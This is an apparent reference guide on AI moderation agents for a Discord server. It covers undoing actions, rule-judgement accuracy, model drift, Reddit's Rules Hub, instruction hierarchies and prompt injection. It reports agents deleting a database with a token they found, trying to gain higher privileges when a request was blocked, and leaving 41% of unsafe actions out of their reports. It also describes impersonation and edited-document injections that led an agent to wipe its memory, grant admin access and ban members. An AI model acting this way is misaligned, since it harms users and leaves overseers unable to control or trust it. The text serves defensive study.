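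Some errors become obvious quickly even without a good complaints system. In an earlier case, a faulty Discord spam filter terminated accounts and banned their internet addresses. Users protested on Twitter and Reddit, and Sportskeeda reported that Discord soon repaired the filter and began restoring accounts. A small server can't rely on a public outcry to expose mistakes. If the camera server's agent wrongly banned one quiet member a week, the rest of its 5,000 members might never notice the pattern.

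In practice, a ban is reversible only if someone is likely to discover that it was wrong. A community can rely less on someone noticing the mistake by making penalties expire unless a moderator renews them. Software that lifts penalties can fail, as Discord's did, so after clearing a member, moderators should check that the person can post again.

### Agents that destroy data by accident

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database to Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives founder Jeremy Crane's account. With a single request, the agent deleted the database and all the backups stored on the same storage volume. The outage lasted 30 hours.

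The agent had run into a problem in a test version of the system. It found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to send the deletion request through the programming interface of Railway, the company that hosted the data. According to Railway, deletions through this interface took effect at once, whereas a person who deleted a volume from its website had 48 hours to undo it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) adds that the interface required no confirmation.

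Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Two days after Crane's public post, Railway had restored the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). It then added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface too. The data turned out to be recoverable, but only because Railway managed something it had first thought impossible, and a customer could not have counted on that.

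The camera server could make a similar mistake with its copies of held messages. If the checking layer saves them in a private channel where the agent can also delete messages, the agent could delete both the original and the copy in one bad decision. The copies should be stored where the agent doesn't have permission to delete them.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) cites similar reports. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database. In another, OpenClaw deleted the email of a director of AI alignment at Meta, who had to run to her computer to stop it. These reports show that accidents happen, but not how often. The paper's own experiment measured how agents behave when a task goes wrong and nobody is trying to trick them.

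Researchers gave agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file, and placed a harmless obstacle in the way, such as a missing or protected file or a web page reported as not existing. The main tests used four agent systems and eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and a small additional test used Claude Opus 4.8. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.85%), the agent did at least one thing the researchers classed as unsafe, of medium or high severity. They found only one such behaviour in 406 successful runs without an obstacle, so the obstacles seem to have been the cause. The 64.85% rate therefore applies to runs with an obstacle, not to everyday use.

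A moderation agent routinely gets errors, because the checking layer returns one whenever it refuses a request. In the scenario closest to this, the agent lacked permission to read a file, but the researchers had left administrator access available without a password. Across 72 runs with GPT-5, they recorded 22 cases in which the agent planned, tried or managed to use higher privileges. A moderation agent might react the same way if its request to time out a user is refused, which is another reason to keep the bot's token out of the agent's reach.

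Agents also took actions that would have been irreversible outside a test. When a web page was missing, agents running GPT-5 contacted outsiders, or prepared to, 113 times in 480 runs. The study's email tool was simulated, but one early trial had real consequences. An agent looking for a missing file downloaded every text file from a researcher's public code repositories. One contained AI safety tests with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

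The most important finding for reversal is that agents' final reports omitted 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours they successfully carried out. A moderator who reads only the agent's morning summary could miss actions that need undoing. A language model did the classifying, but human experts agreed with its behaviour labels 96.5% of the time on a sample. The study has no separate category for deleting data and did not test moderation, so it can't show how often an agent would wipe a channel. It does show that a refused request can lead an agent to act well beyond its task, and that the agent may not report doing so.

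### Preparing to undo an action

Moderators can reverse an action only if they know what the agent did and what the state was before. The copy of a held message should therefore include its author, channel and time as well as its text and pictures. Before a role change, the checking layer should save the existing list of roles.

Few agents have anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, calls rollback the rarest of the capabilities it examined. Undoing effects outside the agent is rarer still. The survey's main concern is that an agent may act on a stored record and later learn that the record was false. Suppose the camera server's agent has a mistaken note that a web address belongs to a fake courier. Deleting the note prevents further errors, but the moderators also need to find every member the agent muted because of it. They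 can do that only if the agent's software recorded which notes it had used when it issued each timeout.

A community can also replace some irreversible actions with reversible ones. For example, moderators can give an agent a tool that hides a channel from ordinary members and keeps its messages intact, instead of one that deletes the channel. A moderator can decide days later whether to delete the channel. This gives much the same protection as Railway's 48-hour delay.

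Some research systems prepare the reversal along with the action. SagaLLM, which *POLAR* describes, works out a compensating step for each part of a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. To reverse the camera server agent's response to the Leica offer, such a system would end the newcomer's timeout, repost the offer in the trades channel if the newcomer qualifies, and write again to the two members the agent had warned. The timeout is easy to end, but the warnings are harder to undo because both members have already read them, and one may have repeated the accusation to people the agent doesn't know about.

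## Judgement: how well language models apply a community's rules

In 2026, Discord's reviewers judged the harmless images correctly, but the software failed to act on their decisions. An agent can have the opposite problem, where the software works as intended but penalises people who have done nothing wrong. How often that happens depends on how well the agent's language model applies the community's own rules, which is harder than recognising abuse.

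### Why toxicity is a poor guide

A toxicity classifier estimates how rude or hurtful a comment would seem to readers in general. "Leica M3, boxed, £900" is polite, but it breaks the camera server's rule 4 if someone posts it outside the trades channel. "You absolute butcher" looks abusive, but the regulars say it fondly to anyone who admits to cutting a shutter curtain with kitchen scissors.

Rules differ between communities because, as Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* puts it, moderators write them for "unique and often highly specific needs". Communities also differ in how they enforce similar rules. *The Gray Area* describes a filter for racist terms that removed a comment whose writer had jokingly called themselves a "europoor". Human moderators reversed removals like this one. In political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for the word "idiot" even when the writers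 were describing themselves, but moderators there rarely objected.

Many rules are also loosely written, and moderators fill the gaps by custom. The camera server's rule 4 covers "equipment", a word nobody has defined. For years the moderators have let members give away expired film in the general channel, without writing down that this is allowed. A model that has only the rule's text might well remove such an offer. The text would support the removal, but every moderator on the server would call it a mistake.

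### Counting mistakes

Three measures describe how often an agent gets its decisions right. **Recall** is the share of rule-breaking posts that the agent catches. The **false positive rate** is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly acts on. **Precision** is the share of its enforcement actions that are correct.

Suppose a large community receives 10,000 posts a day and 2% of them break a rule. Its agent flags 90% of the posts that break a rule and 1% of those that don't.

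| | Agent removes | Agent leaves up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break a rule | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable posts | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 278 removals are correct, a precision of 65%. The agent wrongly removes only one acceptable post in a hundred, but acceptable posts outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so more than a third of the people whose posts it removes have done nothing wrong.

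If p is the share of posts that break a rule, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then:

**precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)**

The agent's precision depends heavily on p, the base rate. If spammers turn up and 10% of posts break a rule, precision rises to 91%. On a quiet day when only 0.5% do, it falls to 31%. The agent's removals are therefore least reliable when few posts break the rules. To reach 95% precision at the original base rate of 2%, the agent would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of its current rate.

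Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the agent's removals are wrong. The agent makes the right decision on 9,882 of the 10,000 posts, or 98.8%, but a program that never removed anything would score 98%. Test sets can also be misleading. If moderators try out the agent on 100 posts that break a rule and 100 that don't, they should expect about 90 correct removals and one wrong one, a precision of nearly 99%. In the real community, where only 2% of posts break a rule, the same agent's precision is 65%.

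One way to raise the base rate is to show the agent only posts that members have reported. If half of those break a rule, the formula again gives a precision of about 99%. The real figure would probably be lower, because people tend to report annoying or borderline posts, and the agent is likely to make more errors on those.

### How often moderators disagree

Calling 98 removals wrong assumes that somebody knows the right answer. *The Gray Area* tested that assumption with public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, covering 4.3 million approvals and removals over the five years up to ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had made contradictory decisions about it. Disputed comments accounted for 13.54% of the actions.

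The paper describes this as one in seven cases, but that overstates the share of comments that were disputed. Each disputed comment has at least two actions, and the logs cover 3.7 million comments, so by this count at most about 8% were disputed. The real level of disagreement could be higher, because at least five in six comments received only one action, so no second moderator recorded a decision on them. A second moderator would probably have disagreed with some of those decisions.

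In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually restoring what the bot had removed. When a bot made the first decision in a dispute, it was a removal 95% of the time. The paper also reports that 46% of disputed cases involved a bot, which is hard to reconcile with the 87% figure unless the lower one is a share of individual actions.

Moderators gave usable reasons for only 594,000 comments, but these suggest what the disputes were about. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Brigading, in which users of one subreddit arrive together to disrupt another, was also more common among disputed cases. Both depend on the author's intent, which may not be clear from the words alone. Formatting rules, such as a minimum length for comments, caused little disagreement.

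The researchers also looked at 11,587 pairs of decisions in which one human moderator overruled another. The moderator who overruled the other had, on average, 51 more days of experience, which the researchers interpret as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But the gap is small for people whose start dates range over thirteen years, and the more senior moderators may only have felt more entitled to overrule a colleague.

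### How models did on the same comments

The researchers tested language models on 24,000 cases from the logs, half of which ended in approval and half in removal. They treated the last recorded action in each case as the right answer.

Macro-F1, the measure used to score the six models, is the average of two F1 scores, one for removals and one for approvals. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on an evenly split sample.

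| Type of case | Lowest and highest macro-F1 among the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, only humans involved | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| Disputed, a human overruled a bot | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Disputed, only humans involved | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Undisputed, a bot involved | 0.38 to 0.51 |

Where human moderators had disagreed, the models performed about as well as chance or worse, though the comparison is rough because each type of case may not have been evenly split. The models did almost as well on comments that a human had restored after a bot removed them as on undisputed human decisions. This is mildly encouraging for a community that wants to replace a crude keyword list, since the models performed relatively well where the list had failed.

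Even the best scores are poor, but a current agent might do considerably better. The tests used GPT-5 Mini, Gemini Flash and four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. The models also saw only the comment and a description of the subreddit with its rules, and couldn't read the rest of the thread or look up the author. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole discussion under review. If the test sample included many of these, the comment alone would often not have explained the moderators' decision.

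*The Gray Area* argues that better models may not solve the problem because disputed comments are inherently harder to judge. The evidence comes from a measure called pointwise V-information, or PVI, which shows how much a comment's text helps a trained classifier predict the moderators' final decision:

**PVI = log₂ p(decision given the text) − log₂ p(decision without the text)**

Half the sample was approved and half removed, so without the text, the classifier gives the actual decision a probability of about 0.5. If reading the comment raises that probability to 0.8, PVI is about 0.68. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, PVI is about −1.32, which means the text was misleading. One disputed comment said that, despite some early doubts, something had been "a good experiment". Moderators removed it, and its PVI was −2.887, so the classifier had given removal a probability of about 7%.

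PVI was generally lower for disputes between humans than for undisputed human decisions, which supports the claim that the text of those comments is less useful for predicting the outcome. An agent might still find these disputes easier than the classifier did, because the classifier read only the text, whereas an agent could open the thread and discover that the "good experiment" was a prank on another subreddit. It is not yet known whether agents that can look things up do better on disputed cases, and this matters more for the camera server than any score in the table.

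Agreement with moderators also varied by community, so a good result in one is weak evidence about another. The researchers estimated that Llama 70B, the strongest of the six models, would match a moderator's decision on disputed cases about 46% of the time in a subreddit where it did relatively badly and 60% in one where it did relatively well.

### Scoring an agent when the moderators disagree

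Suppose two of the camera server's moderators separately judge the same 100 posts and disagree on ten, so no agent could score 100% against both. The agent makes the same decision as both moderators on 81 of the 90 posts they agree on, and it sides with the first moderator on all ten of the others. Its accuracy is 91% when measured against the first moderator and 81% when measured against the second.

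An agent's accuracy score depends partly on whose decisions the test treats as correct. If those decisions come from a moderation log, they may reflect the judgement of the particular moderators on duty. The log may also make the agent look less accurate than it is, because some removals counted as errors may be of posts that no moderator read but that the team would have removed.

Moderators can measure how much they disagree before they test an agent, but the share of all posts on which they agree is misleading when violations are rare. Two people who each picked 2% of posts at random for removal would agree on about 96% of all posts, because both would leave nearly everything alone, but on only about 1% of the posts that at least one of them picked. The camera server's team should therefore measure agreement on the posts that at least one moderator would remove.

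It also helps to report the agent's results separately for posts on which the moderators agreed and posts on which they didn't. Removing a post that all six moderators would have left up is a clear error. If they split three against three, the agent's decision isn't clearly wrong, because the team hasn't settled the question either.

*The Gray Area* recommends sending ambiguous cases to several moderators, or to more experienced ones. This takes longer, but when two moderators disagree about a post with a box of expired film, they find out that rule 4 is unclear and can decide what it should mean. If an agent quietly removes every such post, they may never discover that they read the rule differently.

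### Rules as a prompt

The easiest way to make a model apply a community's rules is to paste them into its instructions, which researchers call policy-as-prompt. Moderators can change a rule by editing a sentence, whereas a trained classifier would need new examples and more training. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard similarly takes a written policy from a developer, then labels each post and explains its decision.

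Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a prompt alone can't guarantee that a model will apply the rules as the community intends. Their short workshop paper includes no experiment, so it can't show how often the approach fails. Its arguments are about what a community gives up even when the model mostly works.

A model may receive instructions from the company that developed it, the developer of the product and the community, in descending order of priority. When these conflict, the model is supposed to follow the higher-priority instructions, which moderators may not be able to see. Conflicts are unlikely over where members may sell cameras, but more likely in a support group for people recovering from self-harm, where the rules may allow frank descriptions that a developer has told the model to avoid.

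Neumann and colleagues also expect moderators to start rewriting rules to suit the model. This can also help members. If the camera server's team adds "expired film doesn't count as equipment" to rule 4, new members will understand the rule better too. Rewriting is riskier for a rule such as "don't be tiresome", which regulars understand well but a model might apply unpredictably. The team could drop a rule its members value because the model handles it badly.

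The third concern in the paper is that moderators who stop applying the rules will lose touch with the community. Moderators learn what members are arguing about by reading difficult posts, and they use that knowledge to revise the rules. This is plausible, though the effect should be smaller if people still handle disputed cases and the agent deals mainly with obvious spam.

The paper concludes that models should only assist or supplement human decisions, partly because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. That reason alone would also rule out keyword filters, yet communities let filters delete spam and hold the moderators who set them up responsible. The important difference is that moderators can predict what a filter will delete from its keyword list, but reading a prompt doesn't tell them how a model will apply it.

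*The Gray Area* provides some support for the practical advice to test prompts before relying on them. The researchers tested eleven versions of their prompt on the four open models. Macro-F1 typically varied by about 0.07 between wordings for the smaller of two Qwen models and by about 0.03 for the larger. Bigger models may be less sensitive to wording, but even 0.03 is noticeable when the best score in the study is 0.61.

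### When the model changes

A prompt that works well may produce different results if the provider replaces the model with a new version. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, measured how much an agent's behaviour on a forum depends on the model version and other technical choices.

The researchers collected about 71,000 pairs of messages from Reddit and Moltbook, another discussion site. Each pair was a post and a reply that challenged it. They showed models some of these pairs, asked them to write the original poster's response or decline to answer, and counted how often each model declined. No model had to decide whether a post broke a rule, and there was no right answer to score. The study therefore measures consistency in a related task, and its results are not direct evidence of accuracy in moderation.

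OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined 12.6% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5.5, declined 40.5%. The difference was 50 percentage points on posts from r/Showerthoughts, where people share idle observations, but only 3 points on posts from r/buildapc, where they discuss building computers. A community that tested the upgrade only on computer questions could have missed almost all of the change.

The size of the shift also depended on the prompt. In another experiment in the same paper, with different wording, GPT-5.4 declined 3.9% of challenges and GPT-5.5 declined 6.8%, a gap of about 3 points. The upgrade clearly had some effect, but the 28-point shift was measured with one prompt on one set of posts, so it would be wrong to treat it as a general difference between the two models.

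In the paper's best-known result for Anthropic's Claude, its command-line agent declined 32% of challenges from r/buildapc with one version of the model and 7% with the next. This result also needs care because the 32% comes from only 40 responses. Zhang and colleagues attributed only about 2.5 points of the 25-point drop to the model version, about 12.5 to the software around the model and 10 to that software's standard instructions, though with so few responses all three estimates are rough. For a moderation team, an update to an agent program such as OpenClaw could therefore matter more than an update to the model inside it.

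Differences between providers were larger still. Without any special policy, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 51.5% of challenges, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B almost never did. The models also differ enormously in size, so the comparison can't show whether size or provider is responsible. Moderators still can't assume that the same prompt will produce the same behaviour if they swap one model for another.

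The researchers also kept the posts the same and changed only the community's name in the prompt. Claude declined between 42.7% and 97.7% of the time, depending on the name. Some variation is desirable, since the same post can call for different treatment in different communities. But the models had only a name to go on, so they must have been relying on general impressions of, say, a philosophy server rather than applying that server's rules.

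Clear instructions reduced the variation but did not remove it. When the prompt told the models to decline every challenge, four of the six did so at least 99.9% of the time. Claude declined 93.5% of the time and Llama 94.2%, although a manual check suggested that the software had misread some of Llama's answers and that its true figure was somewhat higher.

The camera server's moderators can guard against such changes by specifying an exact model version where the provider allows it. They should record that version along with the prompt and the agent software. They can also keep a few hundred past posts with agreed decisions and run the agent on them after every update. If the agent used to remove four of the acceptable posts and now removes thirty, the moderators will see the change before members notice it.

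### Reddit's Rules Hub

The largest trial of this kind of moderation is on Reddit, which announced a wider test of Rules Hub in August 2026. Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post or comment matches the intent of a subreddit's rule. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said that AutoModerator was hard to learn and relied on "brittle keyword matching", according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules*.

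Moderators still write the rules. Reddit says, in an announcement quoted by Social Media Today, that they can choose which rules the system enforces and whether a violation will "send to queue, filter, or remove". These options appear to mean flagging a post, holding it for review and taking it down. Moderators can preview the results before they switch a rule on, and Android Authority reports that they can test it on older posts. Logs then show why the system acted.

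In the terms used earlier, Rules Hub is a language model with a fixed consequence, so its errors are easier to contain than an agent's. In the 10,000-post example, sending every flagged post to the queue would give moderators 278 posts a day to check, 98 of them harmless, and nobody would lose a post by mistake. With automatic removal, those 98 posts would stay down until someone complained or read the log.

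The preview is the most useful feature for a cautious team if it tests the rule on an ordinary day's posts. If the team chooses mainly posts it remembers removing, the rule will look more accurate than it is, as it would in a balanced test. Neither IBTimes UK nor The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) gives an error rate for the system, so each community has to measure the error rate itself.

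More than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub by the time of the announcement, which shows considerable interest but not how well the tool worked for them. In the newsletter *Reddit mods*, Scott quotes a moderator who wrote on Reddit's forum for moderators that AutoModerator is "load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. According to the same newsletter, Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, although the company still intends to move communities to Rules Hub.

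This is one moderator's experience at second hand, and Scott doesn't explain what was wrong with the other six rules. Some may have depended on facts that aren't in the post. For example, subreddits often use AutoModerator to hold posts from very new accounts, and judging a rule's intent doesn't reveal an account's age. The same applies to the 30 days in the camera server's rule 4. Ordinary code can check them more cheaply and reliably than a model can, while the model is better suited to recognising that "free to whoever pays the courier" is an offer of equipment.

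The Next Web reports that Reddit plans for Rules Hub and two other tools to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, while AutoModerator's other functions will stay. Reddit promised not to change existing enforcement until it had tested the replacements with moderators. It offered Rules Hub as an option to all newly created communities and planned a broader release for later in 2026. New communities have few established customs for a model to misinterpret, so success there would be weak evidence that the tool can handle a subreddit whose moderators have been making exceptions for ten years.

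## Authority: whose instructions the agent follows

A model can apply the camera server's rules because they are in its prompt. The agent also reads what 5,000 members write, and some of them will tell it what to do. A moderator may ask it to time out a spammer, a member may ask it to time out a rival, and a scammer may write a post that looks like a message from the server's owner. All of this reaches the model as text, so the operator has to decide in advance who may instruct the agent, on which matters, and how the software will recognise those people.

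### Who can speak to the agent

Companies that develop language models train them to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's ranking, the Chain of Command, is part of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, which settles conflicts between instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives the 2025 order, from highest to lowest, as platform (OpenAI itself), developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns this order. A high rank doesn't guarantee obedience. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to refuse certain harmful requests even from developers and users.

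Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a similar order for Claude models. It names three kinds of "principal", a party on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic, operators and users, with trust declining roughly in that order. Other people in the conversation, other AI agents, documents and search results are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions from them as information.

These rankings fit a conversation with one user better than a chat server. Anthropic decides who counts as an operator or a user by their role in the conversation, and software that connects an agent to Discord may pass on everybody's messages as user messages. A moderator of six years and an account created this morning would then have the same standing. Anthropic does allow an operator to give some users more trust, up to the operator's own level, so the camera server's prompt can explain that moderators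 may order timeouts and members may not. A full ranking for the server might look like this:

| Source | What it may decide | How the software recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The outer limits of what the model will do | Training and the provider's own service |
| Operator | The agent's rules, tools and limits | Access to the agent's settings |
| Community owner | Whether the agent stays, and its Discord permissions | Ownership of the server |
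| Moderators | Individual cases, within the agreed rules | Account ID and current role |
| Members | Nothing about other people, though they can report posts and ask questions | Account ID |
| Strangers | Nothing, though they can report posts | Account ID, with little history behind it |
| Other agents | Nothing; their messages are information | Account ID |
| Posts, files and links | Nothing; they are material to judge | Their place in the request to the model |

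The top of this table can cause trouble within a volunteer team. The operator may be the moderator who installed the agent and have no special standing in the community, yet can rewrite the agent's rules in a minute. The server's owner can take away the agent's Discord permissions or remove it, but may have no access to its prompt.

### Displayed and verified identity

A displayed identity is what an account shows other people, such as its name and picture. A verified identity is one that software has checked against something the person can't change at will. On Discord, members can change their display names, but each account keeps the same ID number. If someone on the camera server copies the owner's name and picture, a person glancing at the chat may be fooled, but a program can still tell the two accounts apart by comparing their ID numbers.

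Verification proves only which account sent a message. Somebody else may be using the account, and its real holder may have no right to give the order. A member with a verified identity, for example, has no authority to order a rival's timeout.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes something it reads for an instruction, upsets the ranking of sources. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) puts four of them in order:

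**system prompt > user > conversation history > tool results**

An operator sets the agent's standing rules in the system prompt, and tool results include any posts or emails the agent fetches. The paper points out that no message is inherently an instruction or data. In its example, an agent is told not to share project details outside an organisation. The same email is harmless after one user request but amounts to an order to send those details out after another. On the camera server, "time out Tomasz for ten minutes" is an instruction if a moderator writes it to the agent, but evidence if it appears in a member's reported post. In an injection, the model acts on the evidence as if it were an instruction.

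A moderation agent is unusually exposed to prompt injection because it has to read posts by the people it may punish, whereas most of the email an office assistant reads comes from people who want nothing from the assistant. These people know the agent will read their posts, lose something if it judges correctly, and can see the result and try again. Neumann and colleagues count prompt injection among the well-known ways to evade a model that moderates from a written policy. A spammer may only want the agent to let a bad post through, but a member with a grudge may want it to punish somebody else. Hostile text can also reach the agent through web pages it opens.

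*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that a model can give too much weight to a lower-ranked request, even though a strong system prompt should in theory override all such text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) measured something similar with 41 conflicts between a system instruction and a user's instruction. All of them concerned formatting, wording or style, so that ordinary code could check whether a model had complied. Of the eight models tested, some favoured the system instruction, some favoured the user's, and for others it made no difference which instruction came from the system. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system instruction more weight.

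Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, usually followed the user. In a further experiment with four of the conflicts, it obeyed the system instruction only 13.2% of the time. The researchers raised this to 53.0% by altering the model's internal activity as it ran. None of the conflicts involved hostile text or a harmful action, so the figures don't measure resistance to injection. They do show that some models can't be relied on to follow a rule just because it is in the system prompt.

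The NOMOS tests described earlier did use hostile text, and on the Slack tasks more than half of the attacks on unprotected agents succeeded. Even a much lower rate would be a problem on a server where people can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

An agent that resists 99% of attempts to manipulate it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't. Sending the same text again may do little, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than that figure suggests.

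### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on live Discord servers. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to six agents, and many of them tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, a memory that lasted between conversations and a shell for running commands. They could use these tools without restriction and could even edit their own operating instructions. Each agent had an "owner", whom this reference calls the operator, and everyone else was a "non-owner". The paper reports eleven case studies.

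The agents did most of what people who weren't their owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. Two of them ran commands and moved files for a researcher who had no connection with their owner. Another researcher claimed to be short of time and got an agent called Ash to give him a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. A different agent refused to give out a social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

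In these cases, the agents judged whether a request looked dangerous but often failed to consider whether the person was entitled to make it. If a member asked for a friendly summary of the week's reports, a moderation agent with the same weakness could reveal who had reported that member.

Strangers could also talk an agent into damaging its owner's property. A non-owner asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, and after repeated requests it wiped its own local email setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the email provider's server.

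One researcher changed their display name to match that of Chris, the owner of the agent Ash. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account ID was wrong and refused. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicions and accepted the name and tone as sufficient proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access.

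The correct ID was available in both conversations, but the model checked it in only one because the software didn't require it to. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same disguise to give Ash a false and very serious accusation against a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and within minutes people were asking about the message.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher later added a table of banned members with invented offences and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed those members from the server, including a researcher on the study. Ash also passed the link to another agent without being asked.

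The web edition of *Agents of Chaos* adds that other instructions in the document told Ash to behave in unusual ways on special days. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the text after each refusal, sometimes using Ash's stated reasons, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Explaining a refusal to help an honest member can thus also help an attacker revise the next attempt. The underlying failure was that Ash treated the document as its own rules without keeping track of who could change them.

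An agent called Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them objected. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and each later offer as insufficient, so Ash kept conceding more. It deleted names from its memory, showed what it had removed and agreed to leave the server. It couldn't leave, because only an administrator could remove it, and the researcher treated its continued presence as further harm. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but answered whenever someone new spoke to it.

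Shapira and colleagues observe that even a perfectly judged response would have failed, since Ash had no way to mute anyone or filter its messages. Ash may have had harsher powers, as it removed members in the constitution case. A moderation agent that can issue timeouts has the opposite problem, because it could silence someone complaining about its conduct. It would be safer for the software to stop passing on that member's messages after a set number and send the dispute to a moderator.

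The remaining cases have less to do with authority. A non-owner told two agents to answer each other, and they kept going for at least nine days. A researcher filled an email server by sending about ten large attachments. Kimi's provider repeatedly cut off an agent's answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong newspaper owner, with only "unknown error" as an explanation. A moderation agent on a support server for exiles could fail in the same way, and neither the operator nor the members would know why. In the eleventh case, which was mostly a success, one agent taught another to download research papers.

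The paper also describes five tests in which agents resisted, at least in part. One agent refused to spread hostile instructions that a researcher had encoded, put in an image or disguised as official configuration. It kept refusing through more than fourteen variations of one approach. Other agents declined to forge an email's sender or to alter stored emails directly. In another test, one agent refused a researcher's request about files and a second agent complied. The first then warned the second that the request looked like manipulation, and they agreed to be more careful. In the fifth test, two agents rejected a stranger who claimed to be their real owner.

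The eleven cases and five refusals can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. They invited people to break the agents and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The setup was also much less restricted than a careful operator would allow. The permissions proposed for the camera server would have prevented several of the worst outcomes, including the removals and the deleted files, but not the confusion over who was speaking.

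### Defences and their limits

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. This would help, but it still relies on the model to compare that ID with the sender's. The software around the agent can do this more reliably by looking up the sender's ID and current role for every message, in every channel, and labelling the message before passing it to the model. The checking layer can then refuse a moderator-only action unless a moderator's account started the request. This method works only where such IDs exist. If the agent also answers email, it can't use a Discord ID to identify who wrote a message.

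The constitution case calls for a different protection, which is to let only the operator edit the agent's standing rules. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that system-level instructions can persist across conversations, which makes an unauthorised change to them worse than a single bad request. The camera server should store its rules where the agent can read them but not write to them. The agent's memory should carry less authority than these rules, since a note there may only record what some member once claimed. Having the agent read its rules directly from the server's rules channel would be convenient, but anyone who can edit that channel could then reprogram the agent.

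Separating content from commands means marking posts as material to judge before they reach the model. OpenAI has taken this approach since its first Model Spec. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, it tells models to assume that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs are untrusted and to treat instructions inside them as information. This approach is weak because the marking and the post both reach the model as text. Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model has no fundamental way to tell instructions from data, so injection is a structural feature of these systems that nobody can simply fix. The refusals they report show that models often do tell the difference, but a moderation team needs more reliability than that when a mistake could punish someone wrongly.

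A community can depend less on the model by dividing the work. The model reads the post without access to any tools and can return only a label, such as "breaks rule 4", "acceptable" or "unsure". Ordinary software then decides what to do. Hostile text in the post may still produce the wrong label, but it can't make the model time out somebody else. The community loses some of the benefits of an agent, because the model can't search the server or open a link before choosing a label.

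The agent should also note any instructions inside a reported post but not follow them. Anthropic similarly advises that Claude shouldn't directly follow instructions in a shared email, but should take their presence into account. On the camera server, a post that tells the moderation agent what to decide is a good reason to hold the post and alert a person. If the layer also holds that account's later posts, the attacker can't make many attempts in quick succession. It shouldn't time anyone out automatically, though, because the poster may be joking or may have copied the text from a scam to warn others.

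### When a moderator wants a rival banned

Suppose two of the camera server's moderators, Ines and Paul, have fallen out, and Ines asks the agent to ban Paul. The request really is from Ines, and she and Paul have the same rank. The rankings that developers use work poorly here. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to prioritize instructions by authority, includes a sample grading prompt in which the later of two instructions with equal authority wins. This makes sense for a single user who changes their mind, but it also lets Paul cancel Ines's request by writing to the agent after she does, and lets her restore it by writing again.

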